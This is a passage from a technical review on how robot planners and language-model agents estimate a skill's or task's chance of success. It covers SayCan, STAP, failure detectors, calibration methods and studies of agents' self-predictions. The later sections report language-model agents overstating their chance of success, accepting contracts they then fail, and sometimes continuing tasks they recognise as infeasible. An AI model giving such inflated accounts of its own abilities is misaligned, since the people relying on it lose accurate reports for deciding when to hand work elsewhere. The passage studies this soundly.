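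On three other tasks, the description given to the language model left out whether a box was within reach. Proposing only complete sequences failed to produce an acceptable plan 80% of the time. Building the plan one skill at a time, guided by the Q-values, produced an acceptable plan more than 90% of the time but solved only 40–60% of the tasks. At least a third of those plans failed, although each had passed the filter and reached its goal in the planner's predictions. A failed skill, a wrongly predicted state or a misunderstood instruction could have been the cause. The full method, which combines the two ways of planning, had fewer failures, both in finding an acceptable plan and in achieving the goal with it.

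Lin and colleagues ran one comparison that changed a single component, the rule for when to stop planning. When the planner built plans one skill at a time, stopping at a goal condition fixed in advance led to success rates 10% higher than using the language model to determine when to stop.

### Good skills with poor estimates

A skill can work well even if its value estimates are poor, because its policy only needs to rank the actions in each state correctly. If a Q-function overestimates the value of every action in a state by 0.3, the best action still ranks first. But the same error misleads a planner that compares that state with another state, or that skill with another skill.

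Xue, Razmjoo and colleagues (2024), in *Logic-Skill Programming*, measured the quality of both the skills and their value functions. They trained robot skills with two common algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC), which STAP also uses, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They ran each skill from 1,000 starting states to find its success rate. Then they took 1,000 random pairs of states and checked how often the value function ranked the two in the same order as the total reward the skill collected from each, which guessing would get right half the time.

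| Skill | SAC: success | SAC: pairs in right order | PPO: success | PPO: pairs in right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 83% | 63% | 95% | 61% |
| Pivoting | 100% | 51% | 100% | 68% |
| Pulling | 100% | 84% | 100% | 72% |
| Picking and placing | 98% | 64% | 100% | 66% |

The pivoting skill trained with SAC never failed, yet its value function ordered states barely better than chance. Xue and colleagues explain that these algorithms mainly learn values near the paths they explore, whereas the test used random pairs drawn from the whole range of states. Their rewards reflected distance from the target and effort, so the figures don't directly measure errors in success probabilities like STAP's, but they do show that a high success rate doesn't guarantee useful estimates.

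To address this, Xue and colleagues used an algorithm that approximates the value function over the entire state space as a large table in compressed form. It ordered 85–97% of the pairs correctly and took less than six minutes per skill to train. The compression works only if the values have a fairly simple structure, and they say the method works poorly with camera images.

Lin and colleagues addressed the problem through the training data. They point out that choosing skills requires more accurate Q-functions than learning a reliable policy does, because the Q-functions must be accurate for failures as well as successes. As a skill improves during training, it fails less often, so its recent data eventually contain few failures. They therefore reversed the usual order and trained the Q-functions before the policy. For each skill, they simulated a million attempts with random scenes and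 parameters, five times as many as each of STAP's original skills made. They trained the Q-functions on the outcomes, then derived a policy from them.

Random attempts have the opposite problem, because only about 3% of random pulls and pushes succeeded. Lin and colleagues therefore adjusted the sampling to keep at least 40 successes for every 100 failures. The resulting Q-functions correctly classified over 95% of the successes, and over 95% of the attempts they classified as successes did succeed. The second figure depends on how common successes are in the test data. At exactly 95% on both measures, and with 40 successes per 100 failures, a Q-function correctly accepts 38 of the successes and wrongly accepts 2 of the failures. Among 1,000 random pulls, of which 30 succeed, the same error rates give about 28 correct acceptances and 19 wrong ones, so only about 60% of the accepted pulls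 would work. Searching near the policy's suggestions avoids most of the pulls that are bound to fail, which is another reason to limit how widely the planner searches.

This approach is feasible when a skill makes one decision with four parameters and a simulator can produce a million outcomes. It is harder to apply to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a continuous stream of movements. Agia (2026) writes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral thesis that includes both STAP and Text2Motion, that using such policies in this kind of planning "remains an open problem". The thesis also presents Sentinel, which needs no examples of failure and monitors a running skill for erratic movements and stalled progress. This can stop a bad attempt early, but it doesn't help a selector decide beforehand which skill to try.

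### Exact positions and chosen shifts

In the simulations of STAP and Text2Motion, the planner received the exact position of every relevant object. A robot with a camera has to estimate these positions. If its estimate for a block is off by 2 cm, the Q-function evaluates a plausible but incorrect scene. SCOD and the eight networks would compute their uncertainty for that same scene, so neither would have a way to detect the error.

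The experimenters also chose changes that were visible in the planner's input. A tipped block has an unusual orientation, and a request to pick up the table names an object that the skill never handled. The input may not reveal that a block is heavier or more slippery than those in training, because it can have the same coordinates as a familiar one. The objects were mostly boxes and a hook, so the experiments provide little evidence about new shapes.

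Lin and colleagues set their thresholds using impossible requests, the same kind of request they wanted the filter to catch. A slightly unusual grip on the hook is a subtler change, and the eight networks could all give similar wrong estimates for it. A stricter threshold might catch more of these cases but would also reject more ordinary plans. STAP's filter had a similar trade-off, improving results a lot when there were distractors and worsening them slightly when there were none. The value of such a filter depends on how often a working robot meets unfamiliar objects, and in these experiments the researchers set that frequency themselves when they designed the scenes.

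## Tests on physical robots

In a real kitchen, objects slip, the light changes and the camera captures only part of the scene, whether or not the experimenter planned it. Each attempt also takes up a robot's time and often a person's, so hardware studies usually have tens or hundreds of trials, while simulations have thousands. The best-known robot test of a selector that uses learned success estimates is SayCan, a kitchen system built by Ahn and colleagues.

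### How SayCan chooses

SayCan runs on a mobile robot with one arm. At each step, it multiplies a language model's relevance score for each skill by an estimate of that skill's chance of success. The robot runs the skill with the highest product, adds the skill's name to the plan and repeats the process until "done" has the highest product.

For picking things up, the success estimate comes from a value function. Ahn and colleagues rescaled its raw output v to

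(v − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2)

and limited the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose someone has spilled coffee and there is no sponge in view. With invented relevance scores and raw value, the choice could look like this:

| Skill | Relevance | Raw value | Success estimate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | none | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Done | 0.05 | none | 0.10 | 0.005 |

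The robot correctly goes to look for a sponge. But if a yellow box on the counter raises the raw value for picking up the sponge to 0.42, the success estimate becomes 0.73 and the product 0.40, so the robot reaches for a sponge that isn't there. Rescaling turns an error of 0.20 in the raw value into an error of 0.67 in the success estimate.

The mistake can also affect later steps, because SayCan adds the skill's name to the plan even if the grasp failed. The language model then scores the next skills as if the robot were holding a sponge, and may give a higher score to bringing it to the person. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high value.

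### Which estimates the robot used

The main text of the SayCan paper describes a learned value function for every skill, but its appendix gives a different account of the trials:

| Skill | What controlled the robot | Success estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | A policy that imitates demonstrations | Learned value, rescaled |
| Go to a place or find an object | Conventional navigation to known locations | A formula based on distance |
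| Put down an object | A scripted movement | Always 1 |
| Done | None | Always 0.1 |

As printed, the distance formula leaves out the distance, so it always gives 1. If the estimate was meant to fall linearly from 1 at 0 metres to 0 at 100 metres, a counter 5 metres away would still get 0.95. Because this estimate was a formula and was not learned, picking was the only kind of skill with a learned success estimate.

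The success estimate came from a different policy than the one that moved the arm. The arm's policy learned by imitation from 68,000 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering ten robots over 11 months, and from 12,000 successful runs by earlier policies. The estimate came from a value function trained by reinforcement learning, largely in a simulator, with a neural network making the simulated images more realistic. Ahn and colleagues combined the two methods because the imitation policies succeeded more often, while reinforcement learning provided the value function.

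The value is the maximum of Q(s, a) over possible movements a, so it estimates how well the reinforcement-learning policy would do after the highest-rated movement. The imitation policy may make a different movement. If the imitation policy succeeds 80% of the time in some state and the reinforcement-learning policy 50%, even a perfect value function gives 0.5. Rescaling can correct a constant gap between the policies, but not one that changes from state to state, for instance because the imitation policy is the worse of the two in states with few demonstrations.

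### Planning and execution over 101 instructions

Ahn and colleagues tested a robot on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where the skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen. Three people judged each plan and each execution, and at least two had to agree for either to count as a success. A plan counted as correct if its skills could achieve the instruction, even if the robot failed to carry them out.

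| | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Without value functions | 67% | not reported |
| Language model writes the steps freely | 74% | not reported |

In the last version, a program matched each written step to the most similar skill. According to the paper's introduction, grounding the language model in this way nearly doubles performance. The planning results show a smaller gain, with the share of wrong plans falling from 33% to 16% when the value functions were used.

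The value functions helped most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current state, such as putting down a can that it might or might not already be holding. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly, compared with 2 without the value functions. On the other 90 instructions, it planned about 87% correctly with the value functions and 73% without them. Replacing the language model with a smaller one called FLAN had almost as large an effect, lowering correct planning from 84% to 70% overall.

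The move to the real kitchen mostly affected execution. For instructions that spelled out the steps, the share of correct plans stayed at 93%, but the rate of successful execution fell from 87% to 47%. The selector may still have chosen well, because picking up the apple is the right step when someone asks for an apple, even if the grasp works only half the time. But a useful estimate should have fallen along with the skills' success rates, and the paper doesn't compare estimates with outcomes for each skill.

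The paper's breakdown of errors doesn't fill this gap. The main text attributes 65% of errors (roughly ten) to the language model and 35% (roughly six) to the success estimates, and a caption in the appendix specifies that these are planning errors in the mock kitchen. In another ten or so instructions, the plan was correct but the robot failed to carry it out. If the robot dropped a can after a high estimate of success, the failure did not count against the estimate.

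The planning rate is weak evidence about the quality of the estimates, as a separate test with drawers shows. Drawer skills had no learned value, and the system treated all of them as possible whenever the robot stood next to the drawer. Over 21 requests, every plan was correct, but the robot carried out only 33% of them successfully. For a plan of four equally reliable skills, this would correspond to a success rate of about 76% per skill. The instructions left little doubt about the order of steps, so the crude estimate did not harm planning. Few of the 101 instructions had the kind of dependence between steps on which SayCan-style planners failed in Text2Motion's simulations.

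### A learned selector in a robot hand

*From Simple to Complex Skills* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied a selector that chooses skills without estimating each one's success separately. A four-fingered hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Its skills rotate the object in either direction about one of three axes, and at each step the selector picks a rotation or stops. The selector learned in simulation from a reward for approaching and reaching the target. It also adds small corrections to the skill's finger movements, and it receives feedback from the skill in the form of numbers that represent the object's shape and physical properties.

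Qi and colleagues compared the learned selector with a rule-based planner only in simulation. The planner used fixed rules to choose a rotation from a noisy estimate of the object's orientation, and it did significantly worse than the learned selector even in the easiest setting. They attribute this to imperfect skills, which the rules don't account for.

The learned selector outperformed the rules only when it received more than the difference between the current and target orientations. With that difference alone, it succeeded 50% of the time, about as often as the rules. Further inputs, including the object's position, recent history and the positions of the finger joints, raised this to 76% without skill feedback or corrections. The corrections raised this to 84% and the feedback to 88%. Since the corrections change the movements themselves, part of the full system's lead over the rules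 comes from them rather than from the choice of skill.

These figures use the simulator's object positions with a little noise added. With positions estimated from the hand's own sensors and the skill's feedback, the full system's success rate fell to 75%. The success rate of a single policy trained from scratch fell further, from 87% to 52%.

The hardware tests used only the learned system, on six objects. Qi and colleagues report 30 attempts per object at turning it about one axis and 20 at turning it about two axes, which requires changing skills.

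| Object | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis ball | 93% | 90% |
| Lemon | 87% | 85% |
| Squishy object | 80% | 75% |
| Ball with holes | 77% | 65% |
| Soft cube | 73% | 60% |
| Tiny cube | 70% | 37.5% |

Training had included no cubes, and the two cubes had the lowest success rates. For most objects, the two-axis rate is at least as high as the square of the one-axis rate, so changing skills doesn't seem to have caused many additional failures. The exception is the tiny cube, which succeeded in 37.5% of two-axis attempts, while the square of its one-axis rate is 49%. A rate of 37.5% is impossible with 20 attempts, so one of the reported numbers must be slightly wrong. The comparison between one-axis and two-axis rates is also rough because some single-axis attempts were half turns. The rule-based planner was not tested on hardware, so it is unknown how much of the learned selector's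 advantage would remain on the real hand.

### Noticing failure during execution

A robot that can't predict failure beforehand may still detect it in time to stop. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure detector for vision-language-action models, which succeed on 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. The detector is a small network that takes in the model's internal activity as the robot moves and outputs a failure score. It learns from successful and failed runs of several tasks, with one label per run.

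The experimenters measured discrimination by how often a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. Chance is 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. Averaged over four simulated tests, the results were:

| Detector | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, simplest network | 81% | 78% |
| Best distance measure | 81% | 74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |

The distance measures compare the model's current internal activity with activity stored from past successes and failures. In one of the four tests, the Mahalanobis distance scored 88% on the training tasks and 53% on new ones, so its good results on familiar tasks did not predict that it would become almost useless. Measures based on the models' own action probabilities were weak. The best of them averaged 62% on new tasks across the two models that provide these probabilities.

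The experimenters collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a physical robot arm. They held out three tasks in each of five different splits. The simplest *SAFE* network again came first, and a second version scored close to the best distance measure.

As with Text2Motion's Q-functions, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common failures are. If a detector catches 75% of failures and raises a false alarm in 25% of successful runs, three in four of its alarms are correct on the balanced data. If the robot fails in only 10% of runs, the same detector produces 7.5 correct alarms and 22.5 false ones per 100 runs, so only one in four is correct.

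*SAFE* sets its alarm threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false-alarm rate if new runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold. Those runs came from familiar tasks, so the guarantee doesn't extend to new ones. In simulation, the detector sometimes raised an alarm before a person would have noticed a problem, but in the two failed hardware runs that the paper describes, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. A selector could use such an alarm to interrupt the skill, but would still need to estimate what to try next.

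### Calibrating a policy's confidence

Many robot policies already assign probabilities to their possible movements, and a selector could try to use these as success estimates. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies*, calibrated three such policies in simulation. They calibrated the probability of choosing the same movement as an expert, which can differ from the probability of completing the task. A robot can open a drawer by pulling a different part of the handle than the expert did, or it can copy the expert's first movement and fail later.

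They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This never changes which movement has the highest probability, so they also changed the selection rule to add up the probabilities of neighbouring movements and choose the centre of the best region.

Suppose one isolated movement has a probability of 0.50, five neighbouring movements have 0.08 each (0.40 in total), and another movement far away has the remaining 0.10. The robot chooses the isolated movement over the group. A temperature of 2 makes the probabilities less extreme, lowering the isolated movement to 0.29 and raising the group's total to 0.58, so the robot chooses the group instead. This can help when the isolated peak is an error, as in the earlier examples of maxima over noisy estimates.

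| Policy | Original rule | Regions, uncalibrated | Regions, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 38.2% | 38.5% | 41.4% |
| RVT | 60.2% | 60.7% | 62.3% |
| CLIPort | 80.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

CLIPort's figures are average rewards, which include partial credit. Calibration used 25 expert demonstrations per task for the first two policies and 100 for CLIPort. The gains for PerAct and RVT are weak evidence because they are less than two standard errors, assuming the runs were independent.

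The effect was larger when Wu and colleagues added small distracting objects to CLIPort's scenes. In block stacking, the success rate fell from 95% to 80% with the original selection rule, but only from 98% to 97% when choosing by region. CLIPort was already well calibrated, so the smaller drop came from the selection rule.

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) compares a policy's confidence with how often it completes the task, a comparison that a selector needs. It finds miscalibration and proposes two corrections. One averages the confidence over different wordings of the instruction, and the other adjusts the confidence for each part of the action separately. *CalVLA* (2026) instead retrains the policy on the outcomes of its attempts, so that its action probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones at a similar point in the same task.

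Some newer policies generate continuous movements and have no action probabilities to calibrate. For these, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate success from how familiar the policy's internal activity is, both before and while the robot moves. They assign a random list of +1s and −1s to every step of the successful demonstrations and train a network to predict the lists. If the network can't distinguish between n steps, its best prediction is the average of their n lists, and the square of each number in that prediction is 1/n on average. The output is therefore smaller in more familiar situations, and it acts as a learned version of the visit counts used for pessimistic estimates.

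A simple curve fitted to labelled successes and failures then converts familiarity into a probability. The curve can correct the overall level of confidence but not how situations rank against each other, so a stuck drawer that looks ordinary would still get high confidence at first. In simulation, Huang and colleagues' estimates were better than the alternatives. Handing control to an expert when confidence fell also improved success compared with never intervening, but handing it over at random moments would probably help too. The researchers also tried the method on a real robot.

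### Predicting and judging outcomes

In *Grounded in Contact*, Kim, Devendran Shanthi and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict how an object will move when a robot pushes, picks or places it. A planner uses the predictions to choose the robot's movement.

A deterministic model predicts a single outcome, so it can average over possibilities such as sliding and toppling, as STAP's dynamics model can. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained models that predict several possible outcomes and their probabilities. The real robot succeeded at picking about twice as often with these models as with the deterministic one. This suggests that representing several outcomes led to better choices, but success rates alone don't measure how closely the predictions matched what happened.

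Other recent systems use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to plan with a robot's skills. In *SkillWrapper* (2025), such a model judges from camera images whether facts needed for planning are true. On two real robot setups, its accuracy on individual facts was generally much higher than planning performance. Errors accumulating across facts could explain part of the difference. One setup had 11 such facts, and if each judgement were independently 95% accurate, all 11 would be correct only 57% of the time.

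*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) prompts the model directly for a success probability. The prompt includes the instruction "do not anchor on 0.8" and refers the model to observed success rates. Like SayCan's rescaling, this is a manual correction that may need to change if the skills or the kitchen change.

Models that judge whether an attempt succeeded can also be less reliable outside their training conditions. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a vision-language model on 52,598 records to judge success from images of an attempt. Its discrimination score was 99.3% on new attempts by the same type of robot but 89.0% on attempts from unseen laboratories and robots. The original model scored 90.0% on those unseen cases, so the additional training didn't improve discrimination there. If such a model's labels are used to train a success estimate, its errors could carry over.

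### Too few attempts and too few failures

SayCan produced 7 correct plans out of 11 in its tests of the robot's current state, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 35% and 85%. Checking calibration takes much more data. Researchers would need about 250 attempts at skills rated at 80% to check that estimate to within 5 percentage points, and they would have to repeat this for other levels and for each kind of unfamiliar situation. A trial of 101 instructions can show that success estimates improve planning, but not whether skills rated at 80% work 80% of the time.

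Researchers also can't use a robot's own records to find estimates that are too low, because the robot never runs the skills it rejects. They can force it to try those skills, as Bagaria and colleagues did in simulation, but on hardware this takes time and may cause damage.

A model trained only on successful demonstrations can't learn where success becomes unlikely, because its training data contain no similar attempts that fail. For SayCan's imitation policies, Ahn and colleagues removed unsuccessful runs and those in which the skill was impossible. This makes sense for teaching a robot what to do, but training a success estimate requires the removed runs.

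They had recorded 276,000 runs by earlier policies and kept only the 12,000 successful ones for imitation. The other 264,000 could have helped train a success estimate on real camera images, although some of these failures would have been out of date.

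## Experiments asking language-model agents to predict their own success

A software agent built on a language model can attempt hundreds of tasks without supervision, and automatic tests can check its work, so researchers can compare far more estimates with outcomes than they can with physical robots. They can also ask the agent how likely it is to succeed instead of training a value function.

The accuracy of these predictions matters because a language-model agent often decides for itself whether to attempt a task, pass it to a person or a stronger model, or decline it. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and declining scores 0. If the agent succeeds with probability p, its average score for an attempt is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so it should accept the task when p is above 0.5. If it predicts a 75% chance of success on tasks that it completes only 30% of the time, it will accept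 them all and lose an average of 0.4 per task.

### What a stated probability is

A robot's Q-function learns from the outcomes of a particular skill, so its output has a defined meaning, whereas a language model asked for its chance of success produces "75%" in the same way as any other text. Unless developers train the model to match its stated probabilities to outcomes, there is little reason to expect the number to match its success rate, and rewording the question may change the number. But a language model can use a written task description or a list of its own recent failures without retraining.

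Researchers also find it harder to tell when a language model is out of distribution than when a robot is. Engineers can list the grasps that a robot practised, but the training data of most large language models are vast and unpublished, so researchers usually can't measure how far a task is from them.

### Predictions before the attempt

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model read a task and replied only with its estimated chance, as a percentage, of solving it in a single attempt. The researchers warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Each model attempted the task in a separate session.

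The experimenters switched off hidden reasoning, the text that some models generate before they answer. Otherwise, a model could have solved the whole task in that text and then judged its finished work instead of predicting its success.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and tended to be better at predicting which tasks they would solve, although most of them were still worse at this than several Llama and GPT models. More capable Llama and GPT models were not clearly better in either respect.

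### Accepting and declining work

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine programming contracts. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model estimated its chance of success. All its earlier contracts, decisions and results stayed in its context, the text it can draw on when it answers.

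The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and received slightly adjusted sets. The 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average. A model that chose perfectly would average $4.50 per series.

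By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also greatly increased their profits. However, every model's average estimate of its own success stayed above 50%, despite the failures in its context.

Better discrimination was not the main reason for the higher profits. An invented example shows how caution alone can raise profits. Suppose a model accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 81% of unsolvable ones, for an average profit of 7 cents per contract. If it raises its threshold and accepts only 65% of solvable contracts and 35% of unsolvable ones, the average profit rises to 15 cents. The same estimates could produce both pairs of rates if they rank a solvable contract above an unsolvable one about 71% of the time.

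The models' decisions were largely consistent with their own estimates. For a given level of earnings, each model mostly accepted contracts when its estimated probability of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. These thresholds were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk. A high threshold could also compensate for estimates known to be too high, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

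This consistency may not hold in other settings. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes the ability to judge whether a task is feasible from the ability to act on that judgement, because an agent may recognise that it can't complete a task and continue anyway.

The contract experiment probably made learning easier than it would be in ordinary work. The models had instructions to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and the task set excluded borderline cases that only some models could solve. But a model that became too cautious learned nothing about the contracts it declined, just as a robot learns nothing about the skills it rejects and never runs.

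### Estimates during and after the work

An agent might make better predictions once it has started working. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing software project. Ten models could make up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of eventual success.

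Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successful runs from failed ones after submitting their work than after the first tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first their estimates rose quickly in runs that would succeed, which made this distinction clearer, but their estimates also rose slowly in runs that would fail, which undid the gain. GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, was the only one that became substantially less overconfident. The models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

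In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used newer models and 100 harder tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work and another, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. When estimating before the work began, the second agent could read the project's files but not run or change anything. When estimating afterwards, it could inspect the proposed fix. In a further version, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

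| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

After completion, the largest gap between estimated and actual success was Gemini's, at 77% estimated and 22% actual. Its estimates beforehand were even less useful. They were close to 100% for almost every task, so a selector could not have used them to choose between tasks.

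For all three models, estimates made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after it. Claude, for example, scored 64% before and 55% after on the measure used for *SAFE*, where chance is 50%. Seeing a plausible fix may make an agent overlook the difficulty of the task. But with only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of the differences was statistically significant.

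The second agent also assessed unfinished work at three points. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The last estimate was below its actual success rate, a rare case of underconfidence. Between the first and last checks, estimates fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed, so an agent that stopped work when its estimate dropped sharply would have abandoned good attempts at least as readily as bad ones. Gemini's discrimination, by contrast, rose from 49% to 64% by the halfway point.

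The estimates fell during the work in this experiment, whereas those of the Sonnet models rose in the earlier study. The working agent made its own estimates in the earlier study, but here a separate agent made them from the record of the work. The models, tasks and instructions also differed, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

### Asking for bugs

In one task, an agent had to make a book catalogue return an additional identifier. Its fix, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer that searched for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the result, and estimated 25%.

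On average, the search for bugs lowered estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. A lower estimate is usually closer to the truth when most attempts fail, even if the reviewer has found nothing relevant. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the reductions for successful and failed attempts:

| Model | Reduction for successes | Reduction for failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
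| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The instruction lowered GPT's estimates by a roughly constant amount, which doesn't help a selector rank attempts. A simple curve fitted to known outcomes corrected GPT's ordinary estimates much better, reducing the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. (This error is the average gap between estimated and observed success rates across groups of attempts with similar estimates.) For Gemini and Claude, the search seems to have uncovered real faults, although the differences between successes and failures were again not statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

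An agent might be overconfident because it favours its own work. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher, by 19 points. GPT's fixes succeeded more often in the full set of tasks, so the preference for them may partly reflect quality. Both models were overconfident about both sets of fixes.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured review of work by three newer agents, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. A language model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims, links each to evidence from the run, estimates the probability of each and multiplies the probabilities. On three benchmarks, this had a lower calibration error than asking for a single number. Multiplying many probabilities lowers the result, so part of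 the improvement may again come from generally lower estimates. The experiment didn't test whether the newer agents can predict their own success, because other models reviewed their work.

King and colleagues also found that one of the simpler methods in their comparison appeared well calibrated while its discrimination was close to chance.

### Harder tasks and less familiar tasks

The experiments on programming tasks don't show whether an agent's overconfidence is similar on all tasks or grows as tasks become less like its training data, because they didn't measure how familiar each task was. A correction based on familiar tasks can fix overconfidence that is similar everywhere, but it will be too small for unfamiliar tasks if overconfidence grows.

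*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared predicted and actual success for agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. The researchers used 100 tasks from OpenThoughts-TBLite and 89 from the more difficult Terminal-Bench 2.1. Before starting a task, each model saw only the description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured actual success over up to 32 attempts per task.

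| Model | Easier: success | Easier: predicted | Harder: success | Harder: predicted | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% | 13 → 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% | 22 → 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% | 38 → 41 points |

(The predicted rates are the success rates plus the reported overestimates.)

Predicted success fell nearly as much as actual success on the harder benchmark. Tmax-9B's success rate dropped by about 24 points, and its predictions, made from the task descriptions alone, dropped by about 22. With roughly 100 tasks per benchmark, an increase of two or three points in the overestimate could easily be due to chance.

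A larger gap between predicted and actual success on harder tasks also wouldn't prove that unfamiliarity caused it. A familiar task can still be hard because it takes many steps. If a model predicted an 80% chance of success on every task, it would overestimate by 20 points on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time and by 50 points where it succeeded 30%, however familiar the tasks were.

An agent can become less overconfident without becoming better at judging itself, simply by succeeding more often. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for terminal work. On the easier benchmark, its success rate was 13 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, while its predictions were only about 3 points lower. Most of the reduction in its overestimate therefore came from its higher success rate.

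On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and the much larger GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Both models may have based their estimates on how doable the task looked in general, not on what they could do themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) supports this explanation with tests of several kinds of behaviour, including capability. Leading models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than small models did, and their predictions fitted the small models' behaviour about as well as their own.

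### A calibrator trained on records of agent runs

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model on its record of successes and failures. In this case researchers know what the estimate learned from, so they can test it outside its training data. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built such a calibrator:

1. They recorded the probability that the agent's language model assigned to each token, or piece of text, it produced during a run.
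2. They reduced these probabilities to 48 features. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, what it is at the beginning and end, and how long the run is.
3. They trained a simple model on labelled runs to give each feature a weight. It adds up the weighted features and a constant and converts the total into a probability of success.

The calibrator needs a finished run, so it can help decide whether to accept a result or try again, but not whether to start. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Another language model labelled the runs and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time on a sample.

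On data like its training data, the calibrator did much better than the agent's own statements. It lowered the calibration error on factual questions from SimpleQA from 0.121 to 0.068. Zhang and colleagues then applied calibrators to other question sets without retraining them. The table compares each of these calibrators with one trained on the new set.

| Training set → test set | Calibration error: transferred | Calibration error: trained on test set's own type | Discrimination: transferred | Discrimination: trained on test set's own type |
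|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 73.2% | 72.9% |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 64.5% | 64.4% |

HotpotQA contains factual questions, like SimpleQA, and transfer worked well. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, both calibration and discrimination became worse.

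The transfer from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to HLE, a collection of extremely hard questions, failed differently. The calibrator ranked runs on HLE as well as one trained for HLE, but its estimates were off by about 50 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the agent reasons about the two kinds of question. The agents also fail much more often on HLE, which could explain why the estimates were so far off even though the ranking was still good. In that case, a small number of labelled runs might be enough to adjust the calibrator's constant. The same adjustment would not restore the calibrator's lost ability to tell successful runs from failed ones on GPQA.

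Unlike the experiments with stated probabilities, these transfers can therefore reveal errors outside an estimator's training data. They still don't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, because both can change from one set of questions to another.

In the last test, Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator on seven sets of questions and applied it to GAIA, whose tasks require planning and tools. The calibrator's calibration error was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA itself, but its discrimination was also lower, at 64.7% against 68.6%. Although it had the lowest calibration error, its average squared error on these unfamiliar tasks was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 that would result from answering 50% every time.

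### When further training changes the agent

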